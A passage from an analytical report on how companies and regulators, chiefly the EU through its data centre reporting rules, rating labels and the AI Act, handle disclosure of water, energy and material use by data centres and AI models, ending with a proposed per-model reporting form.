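Google now publishes annual water consumption for each of its sites, including The Dalles, Oregon, where it agreed to disclose its use only after the newspaper's legal dispute with the city. De Vries-Gao's table lists 1.14 billion litres for that site in 2023. Since Google now routinely publishes this figure, it is hard to believe that keeping it secret was essential.

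Companies can also disclose less over time. In 2024, according to Wan and colleagues, the developer AI21 Labs reported that training its model used 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours and emitted 2 to 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. In 2025, it disclosed neither figure for its new flagship model. Readers lost little without a carbon estimate because the earlier range was so wide, but the energy range had been narrow enough to be useful.

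Latitude Media points out that many large operators don't disclose expected water use when they are choosing a site, and that Google and Meta report a municipality's figures only once the data centre is running. By then the town has already made its decision. Some politicians have asked companies directly. Senator Wyden's office sent Meta a letter with a list of questions about water, with answers due by 29 May 2026.

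### Reasons for not publishing

Google's reason for leaving out electricity water, its lack of control over power stations, applies equally to Meta, which publishes the figure.

By contrast, Brandon Oyer, who heads energy and water for Amazon's cloud business in the Americas, told Latitude Media that efficiency is the best metric and that total volumes are "just big numbers". Efficiency is the right measure for comparing two cooling designs, but a water utility can't calculate total water use from water usage effectiveness (WUE) without knowing the electricity use it applies to. De Vries-Gao found that Amazon did not disclose that electricity use.

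Competition is a more serious reason, because a site's electricity use gives rivals a good idea of its computing capacity. Rivals can even estimate electricity use from water figures. Dividing Amazon's 9.5 billion litres by its WUE of 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour gives about 79 billion kilowatt-hours for its computing equipment in 2025. That looks too high, because Amazon's reported emissions for 2024, at the carbon intensity of its American rivals' electricity, suggest somewhat over 50 billion for the whole company. Growth may explain part of the difference, and the water total and the WUE may cover different sites, but a rival with better information could probably make an accurate estimate.

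Apple and Meta publish electricity use for individual data centres, and Microsoft now publishes it by location, so all three apparently don't consider this disclosure too damaging. Microsoft groups its buildings by metropolitan area, which should address much of the concern that an attacker could use the figures to identify the most important building.

The argument that disclosure helps competitors is strongest for individual training runs, because anyone who knows the energy used and the type of chip can estimate how much computation went into a model. Leading developers guard that number. IBM and Writer publish it, but they have less to lose because they are not racing to train the largest models. Wan and colleagues suspect that the biggest companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little incentive to reach the top. A developer could avoid most of the problem by publishing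 one annual total for all its training, or only the on-site water use, which depends so heavily on cooling and climate that a rival would learn little from it.

Companies can also fairly say that no agreed method exists. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* describes their reporting as largely voluntary, with inconsistent methods and no standard format. But Google and Mistral published figures anyway, and because Google stated what its figure covered, outsiders could add the water used to generate electricity, which Google had left out.

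Bad numbers circulate even when companies don't publish their own. Luccioni and colleagues checked 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 repeated a figure of 3 watt-hours per query or the claim that a query uses ten times as much energy as a Google search. They traced both to a 2023 remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no connection with OpenAI. Someone then multiplied his ratio by a 2009 figure for web searches to get 3 watt-hours. OpenAI later gave a figure of 0.34 watt-hours, about a ninth as large.

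## Reporting rules and standards that exist

Since 2024, the European Union has required operators to report their data centres' water intake, under rules that apply in every member state. Companies that say no agreed method exists are therefore wrong about data centres, though they have a point about individual AI models. Other rules apply to whole companies, to products such as servers, or to AI models. The EU's rule for models covers energy but not water or materials.

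### What European data centres report

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to data centres whose computing equipment has a combined rated power of at least 500 kilowatts, which fifty 10-kilowatt AI servers would reach. The operator reports by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year. An operator that rents out space reports for the whole building, so an AI developer that rents its computing does not have to report.

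Operators report total water input and potable water input, both in cubic metres. The total is all the water that enters the site for the data centre's functions, and potable water input is the part fit to drink. For the total, operators should follow category 2 of EN 50600-4-9, the European counterpart of ISO/IEC 30134-9. Category 2 deducts some reused water. An operator that can't follow it may use category 1 but has to say so.

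Operators do not have to report how much water they discharge or how much water power stations use to generate their electricity. The regulation nevertheless calls the published total "total water consumption", although it includes discharged water. For a cooling tower that discharges a fifth of its water, this total would overstate consumption by a quarter.

Under the regulation, WUE is total water input in cubic metres divided by computing energy in megawatt-hours. One cubic metre per megawatt-hour equals one litre per kilowatt-hour, the usual unit.

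On materials, the regulation requires operators to report only the types of refrigerant in their cooling equipment. Operators also report the computing capacity of their servers, but the benchmark used to measure it tests processors, memory and storage rather than accelerators. Operators don't have to report how many accelerators they have or separate AI from other work.

### What the public can see

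The European database publishes totals and averages for each member state and for the EU. It also gives national averages by size and type of data centre, if the category contains at least three sites. The largest size category starts at 10 megawatts, so an 11-megawatt site and a 500-megawatt AI campus would be averaged together.

The published average WUE is also likely to be slightly too low, because the regulation weights each site by its total energy use instead of its computing energy. Sites that evaporate water tend to need less electricity for cooling, so they get too little weight. Take the evaporative and dry-cooled sites compared earlier, with WUEs of 1.0 and zero and PUEs of 1.15 and 1.35, and suppose that each uses 100 million kilowatt-hours for computing. Together they use 100 million litres for 200 million kilowatt-hours, a WUE of 0.50. The regulation's method gives

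(115 × 1.0 + 135 × 0) ÷ (115 + 135) = 0.46

Figures for individual sites go only to the Commission and the government of the country concerned. The regulation classes them as commercially confidential, which is meant to shield them from requests under EU laws on access to documents and environmental information. This is hard to reconcile with the underlying directive, which tells member states to make operators publish information about their data centres, except for trade secrets. National requirements can differ, and EUDCA, the European data centre trade association, warns operators that knowing the EU framework will not be enough.

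The public knows how much water Microsoft's Dublin data centres withdraw only because Microsoft chose to publish the figure. The EU database would show only Ireland's total.

In the first round of reporting, in 2024, operators could leave out their water input if they explained the technical reasons for doing so. Operators that rent out space could also give incomplete figures for server capacity in the first two rounds. The regulation requires operators to keep a record of their measurement points and devices for ten years, but it does not require an audit. Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking which sites are missing.

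These gaps matter for the EU's new label. The European Commission's draft *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (March 2026) bases the label's thresholds on the first round of data, together with existing laws, standards and benchmarks. The water thresholds therefore rest partly on data from a round in which some operators could omit water figures.

### Grades from A to G

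The European Commission adopted the label on 21 September 2026 in its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres*. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, then had two months to object. CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers* reports that the database is due to generate the first labels by 15 August 2027. Each will carry one grade for energy, based on PUE, and another for water, based on WUE.

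The full list of limits below comes from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), which accompanied the March draft. A July revision left both scales unchanged, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). CircleID gives the same limits for A and G in the adopted version. The last column shows where some of the fleet averages given earlier would fall.

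| Class | PUE | WUE (L/kWh) | Fleet average in this WUE band |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | up to 1.15 | up to 0.1 | Microsoft in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (0.03) |
| B | 1.15 to 1.25 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Amazon, worldwide (0.12) |
| C | 1.25 to 1.35 | 0.2 to 0.4 | Microsoft, worldwide (0.27) |
| D | 1.35 to 1.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | |
| E | 1.5 to 1.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 | |
| F | 1.7 to 1.9 | 0.8 to 1.0 | Equinix, all sites (0.91) |
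| G | above 1.9 | above 1.0 | Google, worldwide (1.15) |

The comparison is only rough, because the label grades single sites in the EU and these companies count different kinds of water.

On this scale, a site could remove about 5% of its annual heat with a cooling tower running at five cycles of concentration and still get an A, but it would get a G if that share passed 53%.

Microsoft lobbied for a looser scale. CircleID found a July filing in Germany's lobbying register in which the company argued that climate, geography and cooling technology strongly affect WUE. It proposed a top grade below 0.3 and a bottom grade above 2.0. Microsoft's worldwide average of 0.27 would then earn the top grade. A site that used an efficient cooling tower to remove all its heat year-round would avoid the bottom grade, which is hard to justify in a rating of water efficiency.

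### Small changes that can move a grade

The March draft also bases the WUE formula on fresh water instead of all incoming water, and replaces drinking water with fresh water as the second quantity that operators report. The Commission made these changes for consistency with the Water Framework Directive, the EU's main law on rivers and groundwater. Operators use the national legal definition of fresh water where one exists, so the same supply could count towards the grade in one country but not in another.

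Linklaters expects the change to worsen the grade of some operators that use river water or groundwater. This seems unlikely, since the 2024 formula already counted all incoming water, and counting only fresh water can't increase the total. But the draft also removes the deduction for water sent elsewhere for reuse, which could raise some sites' WUE.

The July revision measures computing energy at the server racks, closer to the machines than before. Linklaters expects this to improve PUE, but the change appears to make it worse. If a site takes in 10 million litres of fresh water and supplies 100 million kilowatt-hours to its computer rooms, of which 3 million are lost in the wiring before the racks, its WUE rises from 0.100 to 0.103, its water grade falls from A to B, and its PUE rises by 3%.

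The March draft also mistakenly divided cubic metres by kilowatt-hours, which makes every result a thousand times too small and would give almost every data centre in Europe an A. The limits are clearly meant to be in litres per kilowatt-hour, the unit that both Linklaters and CircleID use.

### What the label leaves out

The Commission had to amend its confidentiality rule to publish the labels. Under the March draft, a label lists the data centre's name, operator, location, size category, grades and share of renewable energy, but not the volume of water.

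A reader can estimate only roughly how much water a site uses. A site of 2 to 10 megawatts with a C for water, running at full power all year, could use between 3.5 and 35 million litres. Above 10 megawatts, the size category has no upper limit, so neither does the estimate. The draft also gives the location as a statistical region, typically home to 150,000 to 800,000 people, whereas the 2024 regulation used the municipality.

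According to Linklaters, operators can volunteer for a label while a data centre is still being designed or built. This addition may help towns more, because that is when local officials most need the information. Sites below 500 kilowatts can also volunteer. Data centres that support defence or civil protection are exempt.

### One scale for every climate

The most prominent complaint about the label is that it uses one scale everywhere. In *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, Peters (2026) reports that CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objects to judging Finland and southern Spain by the same criteria. Data centre operators made a similar point through the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact (CNDCP), whose *Recommendations on the Draft Delegated Act on EU Data Centre Rating Scheme* (2026) calls for a single score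 adjusted for climate and warns against concentrating development in naturally favourable places.

The Green Web Foundation, which campaigns for a fossil-free internet, also wants location to count, but for a different reason. Its *EU Datacentre sustainability labelling proposal response* (2026) points out that a low WUE matters more in an arid part of Spain than beside a glacial river in Norway.

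These two requests conflict. Adjusting for climate would let a site in hot, dry Spain evaporate more water without getting a worse grade, while adjusting for water stress would lower the same site's grade. The climate adjustment is fair if the grade is meant to show how well engineers have done in the local climate, but if it is meant to protect rivers, the adjustment would be most lenient in some of the places with the least water to spare. If water is the only concern, a label that steers data centres towards cool, wet places is useful.

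The Commission responds that the scheme is mainly for comparing data centres in the same region. CircleID reports that each label must come with an explanation of how climate affects the grades and why water efficiency matters more in some places than others. But in the March draft this explanation is the same for every label, so it can't include the water stress at a particular site.

The draft label shows the site's cooling degree days, which measure how far and for how long the outdoor temperature stayed above 21°C. This helps with PUE but is less useful for WUE, because it ignores humidity, which also affects how well a cooling tower works.

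Peters also objects that a better water grade may mean a worse energy grade. Of the two imaginary sites used above, the evaporative one would get an A for energy and an F for water, while the dry-cooled one would use 17% more electricity and get a C for energy and an A for water. The trade-off is real, but Peters goes too far in claiming that the scheme restricts evaporative cooling, because it sets no limits. Showing two grades lets buyers and officials decide which matters more to them. The single score that operators want would need a fixed exchange rate between water and electricity.

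The more serious omission is computing efficiency, which the Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) raises. If an operator replaces its servers with ones that do the same work on half the electricity, the site may well use half as much cooling water. Its WUE and its grade would stay the same, because WUE is the ratio of water to electricity and both would fall together.

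The Commission defends the scheme by saying it used only data operators already report, to avoid adding to their work. It also dropped some indicators, such as data traffic, that parts of the industry found hard to supply. This is a reasonable way to get a first version running. Linklaters reports that the Commission must review the scheme by 31 December 2028, and that the review may consider measures of computing performance, a combined score and partial auditing of the data.

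### From labels to limits

The label's definitions may soon matter more, because the Commission is preparing minimum performance standards. ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) says that a public consultation runs until 14 December 2026 and that the Commission plans to propose legislation in the second quarter of 2027. The supporting study started in early 2026 and lasts 24 months, so the proposal is due before the study ends.

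According to the Uptime Institute, an earlier report for the Commission recommended minimum values for PUE, WUE and renewable energy. CNDCP expects the standards to build on the rating scheme. If they do, a choice such as where to measure computing energy could determine whether a site meets a legal requirement.

Some in the industry think there are enough rules already. In *Enhancing water resilience in the data centre industry* (2025), the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE lists overlapping requirements and urges caution about new ones. It notes that the Water Framework Directive already covers permits, monitoring and wastewater. However, a permit can limit how much water a site takes from a river, but it doesn't give the public a figure to compare with other sites.

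National law can go further than requiring reporting. In April 2026 both houses of the French parliament adopted a bill that would let authorities refuse building permits for data centres in areas with structural pressure on water, according to Jones Day's *Green data centers pioneering energy efficiency and sustainability in the EU* (2026).

### What the EU AI Act requires of a model

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the main law requiring resource data about individual models. Annex XI requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to document the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Developers who don't know this figure may estimate it from the computing resources they used. The annex does not mention water, hardware materials or where the model was trained.

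Developers must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, but need not publish it. A developer that discloses nothing in the transparency audits described earlier may therefore still have an energy figure on file. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the Act classes them as posing systemic risk.

The general-purpose AI code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Developers who use its documentation form report training energy in megawatt-hours. For inference, they report how much computation a benchmark takes rather than the energy, so even the regulators would not learn how much electricity a widely used model consumes in service.

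A training figure in megawatt-hours would help with water, but not enough without the location, as the wide range of estimates for GPT-3 showed.

Article 40 of the Act tells the Commission to request technical standards on reporting and documentation that would help reduce high-risk AI systems' use of energy and other resources. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct on environmental sustainability. Neither article requires developers to report how much water or metal is used.

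### Rules for companies and products

Company reporting has the most mature definitions of water use. Companies that follow GRI 303, a standard from the Global Reporting Initiative, report their water withdrawal, discharge and consumption, with separate totals for areas of water stress. They also separate fresh water from other water, counting water as fresh if it contains no more than 1,000 milligrams of dissolved solids per litre. This fixed limit avoids the problem of national definitions in the EU label. GRI standards are voluntary unless a government or stock exchange requires them.

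The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) are compulsory for the large companies that EU law covers. The original 2023 version requires companies to report their total water consumption and how much of it occurs in areas at water risk (standard E3), and the weight of materials they use in their products and services (E5), but they can leave out topics they assess as immaterial to their business. The EU has since moved to simplify the standards and exempt many companies.

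These totals cover everything a company does. A cloud company could comply fully with both sets of standards and still publish nothing about AI.

At product level, a 2019 EU ecodesign regulation requires server manufacturers to state whether the amounts of cobalt in the batteries and neodymium in the hard disks are each less than 5 grams, 5 to 25 grams or more than 25 grams. The information is for repairers and recyclers. The disclosure is very small, but it shows that regulators can ask for material data without making a manufacturer reveal its designs. The rule doesn't cover the copper, tin or gold in an accelerator.

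### Voluntary standards for measuring AI

Under ISO 14046, the international standard for water footprints, a result must assess environmental impact to be called a "water footprint", for example by weighting water use for scarcity. A total in litres is only an inventory result, so most published "water footprints" of AI models, including the GPT-3 estimate, would not qualify. The standard can apply to a product, a process or an organisation, but it has no rules specific to AI, such as how to divide a data centre's water use among the models that run there.

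The French standards body AFNOR comes closest to filling that gap with SPEC 2314, a 2024 framework for "frugal AI" that sets out how to assess an AI service over its life cycle and communicate the result. AFNOR Specs, which working groups agree on fairly quickly, have less standing than full national standards. Mistral drew on SPEC 2314 for its life cycle assessment, but the company could follow the framework without publishing its energy data or inventory.

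The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has a broader method, Recommendation ITU-T L.1410, for life cycle assessment of digital equipment, networks and services. An analyst could use it for an AI service, but would have to settle the questions specific to AI, such as whether to count failed training runs.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission have also produced a technical report on the environmental sustainability of AI systems, ISO/IEC TR 20226. Like other technical reports, it gives information and contains no requirements to comply with. IEEE, the engineers' association, has a project to standardise how to measure AI's environmental impacts, called P7100. The "P" means it is still a project rather than a published standard.

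The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, has a more precise formula, but only for carbon. Its Software Carbon Intensity measure, which is also an international standard (ISO/IEC 21031), is

SCI = (E × I + M) ÷ R

In the Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) formula, E is the energy the software uses, I is the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour, M is the software's share of the emissions from making the hardware, and R is a unit such as one user or one request. The Green Software Foundation has extended the measure to AI. The formula has nearly the same structure as Li and colleagues' water equation, so a developer who calculates the SCI of an AI service already has much of the data needed for a water estimate, though the SCI doesn't require one.

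### American laws

US states have focused on carbon and on permission to build. California's Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act of 2023 requires large companies that do business in the state to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions, but not their water use. In 2025 the legislature passed AB 93, which would have required data centres to report their water use, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting rules without understanding their full impact. Also in 2025, Minnesota passed a law requiring developers of the most water-intensive data centres to consult the state before they apply for a water permit.

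In 2024, US senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, which would have ordered a study of AI's environmental effects and set up a system for companies to report them voluntarily. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

The table compares the main rules and standards by what they ask for.

| Rule or standard | Applies to | Status | Water | Materials | Individual models |
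|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2024/1364 | Data centre | Binding | Total and potable input | Refrigerant types only | No |
| EU rating scheme | Data centre | Adopted, first labels due in 2027 | Grade from A to G | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Model | Binding | No | No | Energy only, not public |
| ESRS E3 and E5 | Company | Binding for companies covered | Consumption | Weight of materials | No |
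| GRI 303 | Company | Voluntary | Withdrawal, discharge and consumption | No | No |
| EU server ecodesign rules | Server | Binding | No | Cobalt and neodymium, in ranges | No |
| ISO 14046 | Product, process or organisation | Voluntary | Impact-based footprint | No | Possible, but no AI rules |
| ITU-T L.1410 | Digital equipment, networks and services | Voluntary | Through life cycle assessment | Through life cycle assessment | Possible, but no AI rules |
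| AFNOR SPEC 2314 | AI service | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software Carbon Intensity | Software, including AI | Voluntary | No | No | Carbon only |
| IEEE P7100 | AI system | Draft | Not settled | Not settled | Intended |

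## What a reporting standard would have to define

No binding rule yet requires developers to report how much water or metal a particular model used. A standard that did would have to define its terms precisely. A hypothetical training run shows how much each definition can change the result.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 accelerators for three months, and the computing equipment uses 20 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 20 million kilowatt-hours. The site consumes 0.3 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing and has a PUE of 1.15. Generating the site's electricity consumes 3 litres per kilowatt-hour.

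On site: 20 million × 0.3 = 6 million litres

At power stations: 20 million × 1.15 × 3 = 69 million litres

### Which computing belongs to the model

The 20 GWh covers only the run that produced the finished model. A standard that counted only that run would suit auditors, because a single run has a start, an end and a log, but for Moshi it would leave out more than 96% of the computing. López-Rauhut and colleagues found that 71% went to design and tuning, almost 14% to debugging and failed runs, and another 11% to safety analyses and ablation studies, which change or remove one part of a model to see what it contributes.

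Counting everything is difficult because research often serves several models. Kyutai was a new laboratory and built Moshi from scratch, so nearly all its work could be attributed to one project. López-Rauhut and colleagues think the boundary between projects is less clear at laboratories that build on their own earlier models.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) avoids this boundary by looking at whole companies. It compares a year's spending on research computing with the estimated cost of the final runs for models released about three months later. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. Their share of energy is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do.

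A workable rule would require developers to report separate figures for the final training run and the project's other logged runs, and to report general research only in an annual company total. Without that total, a developer could make a model's footprint look smaller by relabelling its experiments as general research.

A standard could limit record-keeping by requiring individual records only for runs that use more than about one GPU-month, and a single estimate for everything smaller. In Moshi's logs, which exclude the text model it was built on, runs above that size made up 13% of all runs and 89% of the computing.

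### Fine-tuned models and other descendants

Developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. If the total reported for each fine-tuned model includes the water used to train the original, that water is counted many times.

A model built on another should name its parent and report only the footprint of the training it added. Otherwise, the shared training is counted more than once. For example, the two 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 share a base model whose training consumed 1.95 million litres of water, according to Morrison and colleagues. If both versions reported the whole base along with their own finishing stages, their figures would add up to 4.04 million litres, almost twice the 2.09 million actually consumed.

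*Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues, 2026) proposes a voluntary reporting scheme. A model's web page would list the model it was derived from, its hardware, training hours and region, along with its water use and how the developer estimated it. Public dashboards would add up these figures for each family of models.

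They argue that fine-tuning can use more computing in total than the original training. For Llama 3, they estimate that it used 0.5 to 3 times the base model's 7.7 million GPU-hours, citing 146 known descendants that took between 1 and 500 GPU-hours each. Those figures do not support the claim. Even if all 146 took 500 GPU-hours, the total would be 73,000, or about 1% of the base model's. Reaching even the low end of the estimate would take 7,700 fine-tuned models at 500 GPU-hours each.

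*Hugging Carbon* also attributes a small share of training emissions to fine-tuned models, about 4,000 of 60,000 tonnes across 5,227 open models with more than 5,000 downloads each. The survey leaves out less popular models, which are far more numerous, and measures carbon rather than water. Still, leaving out a developer's own experiments looks like a much bigger omission than leaving out the models later fine-tuned from its model. A standard could reasonably require everyone who fine-tunes a model to name the parent model, which takes almost no effort, and require water and hardware figures only above a certain amount of computing.

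A standard would need a separate rule for distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (Bistline, Ulissi and colleagues, 2026), a carbon accounting framework led by the software company Watershed, would attribute to the student the energy used to generate that output, but leave the energy used to train the teacher with the teacher. The paper compares this to recycled aluminium, whose footprint includes the energy for reprocessing but not for the original smelting. The rule would encourage distillation, although it understates the footprint of a student that could not exist without its teacher. Ignoring generated data would be worse, since for Olmo 3, producing that data took slightly more water than the final training runs.

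### Dividing training among later uses

Many readers want a per-prompt figure that includes training. The imaginary model's 75 million litres come to 7.5 millilitres per prompt if people send it 10 billion prompts, and 0.75 millilitres if they send 100 billion.

Using 0.24 watt-hours to answer a prompt at the same site would consume about 0.8 millilitres of water. Training would therefore make up nine-tenths of the combined figure in the first case and about half in the second, even though the training run is the same in both.

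Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment*, set out the full calculation:

Footprint per use = running the model once + (time on the hardware ÷ hardware life) × making the hardware + (experiments + training) ÷ total lifetime uses

They argue for including every stage because developers can move computing from one stage to another. For example, developers may have a reasoning model do more computing per answer instead of training it further, and a figure for either stage alone would miss this tradeoff. In their example, the carbon footprint per use of OLMo 2 7B depends heavily on total use until people have used the model tens of billions of times.

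Nobody knows a model's total lifetime output when it is released, and the developer may never find out. Bistline and colleagues point out that the developer cannot see traffic from customers who reach the model through a cloud company. No one can count the prompts that people run on their own copies of an open model. In the framework's worked example, raising the assumed lifetime output from 10 trillion to 1 quadrillion tokens cuts training's share of emissions from 83% to 5%.

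Bistline and colleagues therefore recommend reporting training on its own line. This would still meet Fernandez and colleagues' aims, because readers could combine the training and per-prompt figures for any level of use. Suppose one model uses 75 million litres of water for training and 0.8 millilitres per prompt, and another uses 150 million litres and 0.5 millilitres. The second uses less water overall if each answers more than 250 billion prompts.

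The framework also lets developers publish only a ratio, training emissions per million tokens, without the total emissions or the number of tokens used to calculate it. This protects commercial secrets, but a developer could make the ratio as small as it liked by assuming that the model will be used heavily for a long time. The ratio is therefore better published alongside the total than in place of it.

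### The unit for everyday use

For inference, Bistline and colleagues choose a million tokens as the functional unit, because providers already bill by the token. They count input and output separately, since an output token takes about three times as much energy as an input token.

Measuring a footprint per token has two problems. Different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and the unit does not penalise long-winded models. A footprint per completed task would fix the second problem, but it would need an auditable measure of output quality, and there seems to be none yet.

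Fernandez and colleagues would let the unit of measurement depend on who will use the figure. A developer might want the footprint of a family of models, and a customer that of a batch of queries. This is normal in life cycle assessment, but entries in a public register need a common unit so that people can compare them. It would be safer to require companies to report each service's total annual water use and the number of tokens it processed, and let them add figures per prompt or task if they explain them. The total should include water used by the smaller models that screen prompts for safety or choose which model answers.

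### Idle machines

Operators keep some machines running in case demand rises, and a reserved cluster may sit idle for days between training runs. Bistline and colleagues count this idle capacity. López-Rauhut and colleagues left it out for Moshi because they assumed other customers were using the machines, but if every customer assumed that, no model's footprint would include idle time.

A simple rule would assign a machine's footprint to whoever reserves it, and have the operator divide the footprint of any unreserved capacity among its customers in proportion to their use. An efficient developer could fairly object to being assigned part of the footprint that results from an operator's poor planning. Listing the idle share separately would address this objection and show customers which operators waste the most.

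Machines can also sit idle during a run. During reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, the GPUs that updated the model spent about 75% of their time waiting for other GPUs to generate answers. An electricity meter records the energy they used while waiting, but an estimate based on the number of arithmetic operations would probably miss it.

### Definitions for water

*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a research review, defines water use as "freshwater withdrawals or consumption". That definition is fine for sorting papers into categories, but on a reporting form the "or" would let each company report whichever figure is smaller.

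Raza and colleagues ask only for consumption, because it bears more directly on local scarcity. A utility also needs to know the withdrawal, since it has to supply all of that water. Reporting both figures adds one line to the form. If cooling towers consume 80% of the water they take in, the imaginary run withdraws 7.5 million litres, consumes 6 million and discharges the other 1.5 million.

The form should also list on-site withdrawal by source, with separate lines for drinking water, other fresh water, recycled wastewater and salty water. Recycled wastewater needs counting, even though some operators would like to leave it out. A treatment works might otherwise have returned that water to a river that people downstream depend on.

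Generating electricity accounts for 92% of the water consumed by the imaginary run. Raza and colleagues would combine this water with on-site water in a single ratio. Bistline and colleagues explain that it is harder to estimate than carbon because plants that burn the same fuel emit similar amounts of carbon per kilowatt-hour, but their water use depends on the cooling system, the climate and the water source. Water data are also not available in the same regional detail as carbon data.

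That is a reason to show the inputs rather than omit the figure. A developer could report the kilowatt-hours drawn from each regional grid, the water factor it applied and how it treated reservoir evaporation. The kilowatt-hours would remain useful when someone published better factors. If the developer also wants a figure based on its clean-energy contracts, the provider would have to spread the contracts across all its computing, as the carbon framework requires, rather than assign them to whichever product it was advertising.

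A standard would also have to require operators to report where and in which season the water was consumed. If the imaginary site used electricity steadily but evaporated water only in the three hottest months, the run would consume 24 million litres in summer or none in winter, rather than the 6 million that the annual average gives. Monthly site readings would prevent this error. The operator should also report the whole site's highest daily water demand.

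*EU Data centre labels and why transparency is just the start* (Marasco, 2026) proposes adding a water-stress category from the Aqueduct atlas to the EU's data centre label. Marasco works for nLighten, a data centre operator. Printing the category beside the water use in litres would take little effort and leave the original figure unchanged.

Marasco also wants ratings to describe how a building performs under standard conditions, regardless of local weather or customer demand. This would help a buyer compare designs, but a water utility would still need actual readings because it has to supply the building in all weather.

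### Definitions for materials

The research review defines material use as critical minerals and other inputs across the supply chain. That could mean the grams of copper in a card or the tonnes of rock from the mine, so a standard would have to list the specific quantities to report, in order.

A standard would first have to define how to count the hardware, including servers and network switches as well as accelerators. A run that occupies 10,000 accelerators for a quarter of a year uses 2,500 accelerator-years. Its share of the hardware is 500 accelerators if each lasts five years, or about 833 if each lasts three.

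Those counts assume constant use. At 60% use, a five-year life also gives 833 cards, so the form should include both the years in service and the share of time in use.

The second item is a bill of materials, which lists the mass of each element in each type of device. The chip maker could supply it once for all customers. If exact amounts would reveal too much about a design, the maker could give ranges, as EU rules already allow for two metals in servers.

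An analyst can calculate a mineral depletion score from that list of masses, provided the standard fixes the scarcity weights. Until it does, developers would have to rely on outside models. Two such models for the H100 give 3.0 and 4.5 kg of antimony equivalent for 500 cards, and the model with the higher estimate gives 7.4 kg for 833 cards. The masses should appear alongside the score so that others can apply different weights.

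Water used in chip factories is the largest gap in the supplier data, though perhaps not in the total. At an estimated 100 litres or so for an H100's main chip, 500 cards would take about 50,000 litres, less than 0.1% of the run's other water. Even a figure a hundred times higher would be less than the water consumed on site. Chip-making water may matter more near the factory. Li and colleagues cite average recycling rates in Singapore of 45% for wafer plants and 23% for semiconductor plants, so the local supply has to replace much of the water they use. Chip makers should report withdrawal and consumption per working chip, and name the river basin.

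Companies could base the working life of equipment and buildings on a standard assumption or their own records. Bistline and colleagues assume four years for accelerators at large cloud companies, while Amazon's cloud division assumes six for its server racks and 50 for its buildings. Records of when machines retire would be better, because some accelerators leave service before their footprint has been fully assigned. The operator could include the remainder in its annual report to avoid revising old filings.

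Disposal happens years after a developer files its form, so the kilograms resold, recycled and untraced also fit better in that annual report.

### The form a developer would file

The form below adds one assumption, that the project's other runs used three times as much energy as the final run, at the same site and on the same kind of hardware. The top of a real form would also list the parent model, the site, the water utility, the regional grid and the dates.

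| Item | Final run | Other project runs | Basis | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing energy | 20 GWh | 60 GWh | Metered | Cloud operator |
| Total energy, PUE 1.15 | 23 GWh | 69 GWh | Calculated | Cloud operator |
| On-site water withdrawn, all drinking water | 7.5 million L | 22.5 million L | Site meter, shared by energy | Cloud operator and utility |
| On-site water consumed | 6 million L | 18 million L | Site meters, shared by energy | Cloud operator |
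| Electricity water consumed, 3 L/kWh | 69 million L | 207 million L | Regional average | Power companies |
| Accelerator-years | 2,500 | 7,500 | Job logs | Developer and cloud operator |
| Cards used up, five years at full use | 500 | 1,500 | Assumed life | Cloud operator |
| Mineral depletion | 3.0–4.5 kg Sb eq | 9–13 kg Sb eq | Outside models | Chip maker |
| Chip-factory water, main chip only | 0.05 million L | 0.15 million L | Rough outside estimate | Chip maker |

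The developer has very little of this data unless it owns the data centre. A developer that rents its computing would need a contract requiring the operator to pass on the figures. Cloud companies already do something similar for carbon, and could do the same for water. Amazon launched a dashboard in April 2026 that gives customers their emissions by service and region, and an outside firm verified it.

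The form covers only training. A heavily used model would also need an annual form for inference, since Google has reported that inference takes about 60% of its AI power, and Meta has reported about 70%.

### Data quality and uncertainty

The "basis" column matters as much as the numbers. Raza and colleagues would let a developer without local water data use a regional default if it states the data's quality and an uncertainty range. The developer could also mark the field "data unavailable", which is better than leaving it blank because readers may take a blank for zero.

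A standard should base its error ranges on how closely estimates match the emissions that developers have published. *Hugging Carbon* sorts models by how much their developers disclosed, then tests its method by hiding known values and estimating them. With partial data, 90% of its estimates were within a factor of about 1.2, and with minimal data within a factor of about 2. But when it compared its estimates with published emissions, only 74% fell within a factor of 2, even after it had removed unreliable disclosures and extreme errors.

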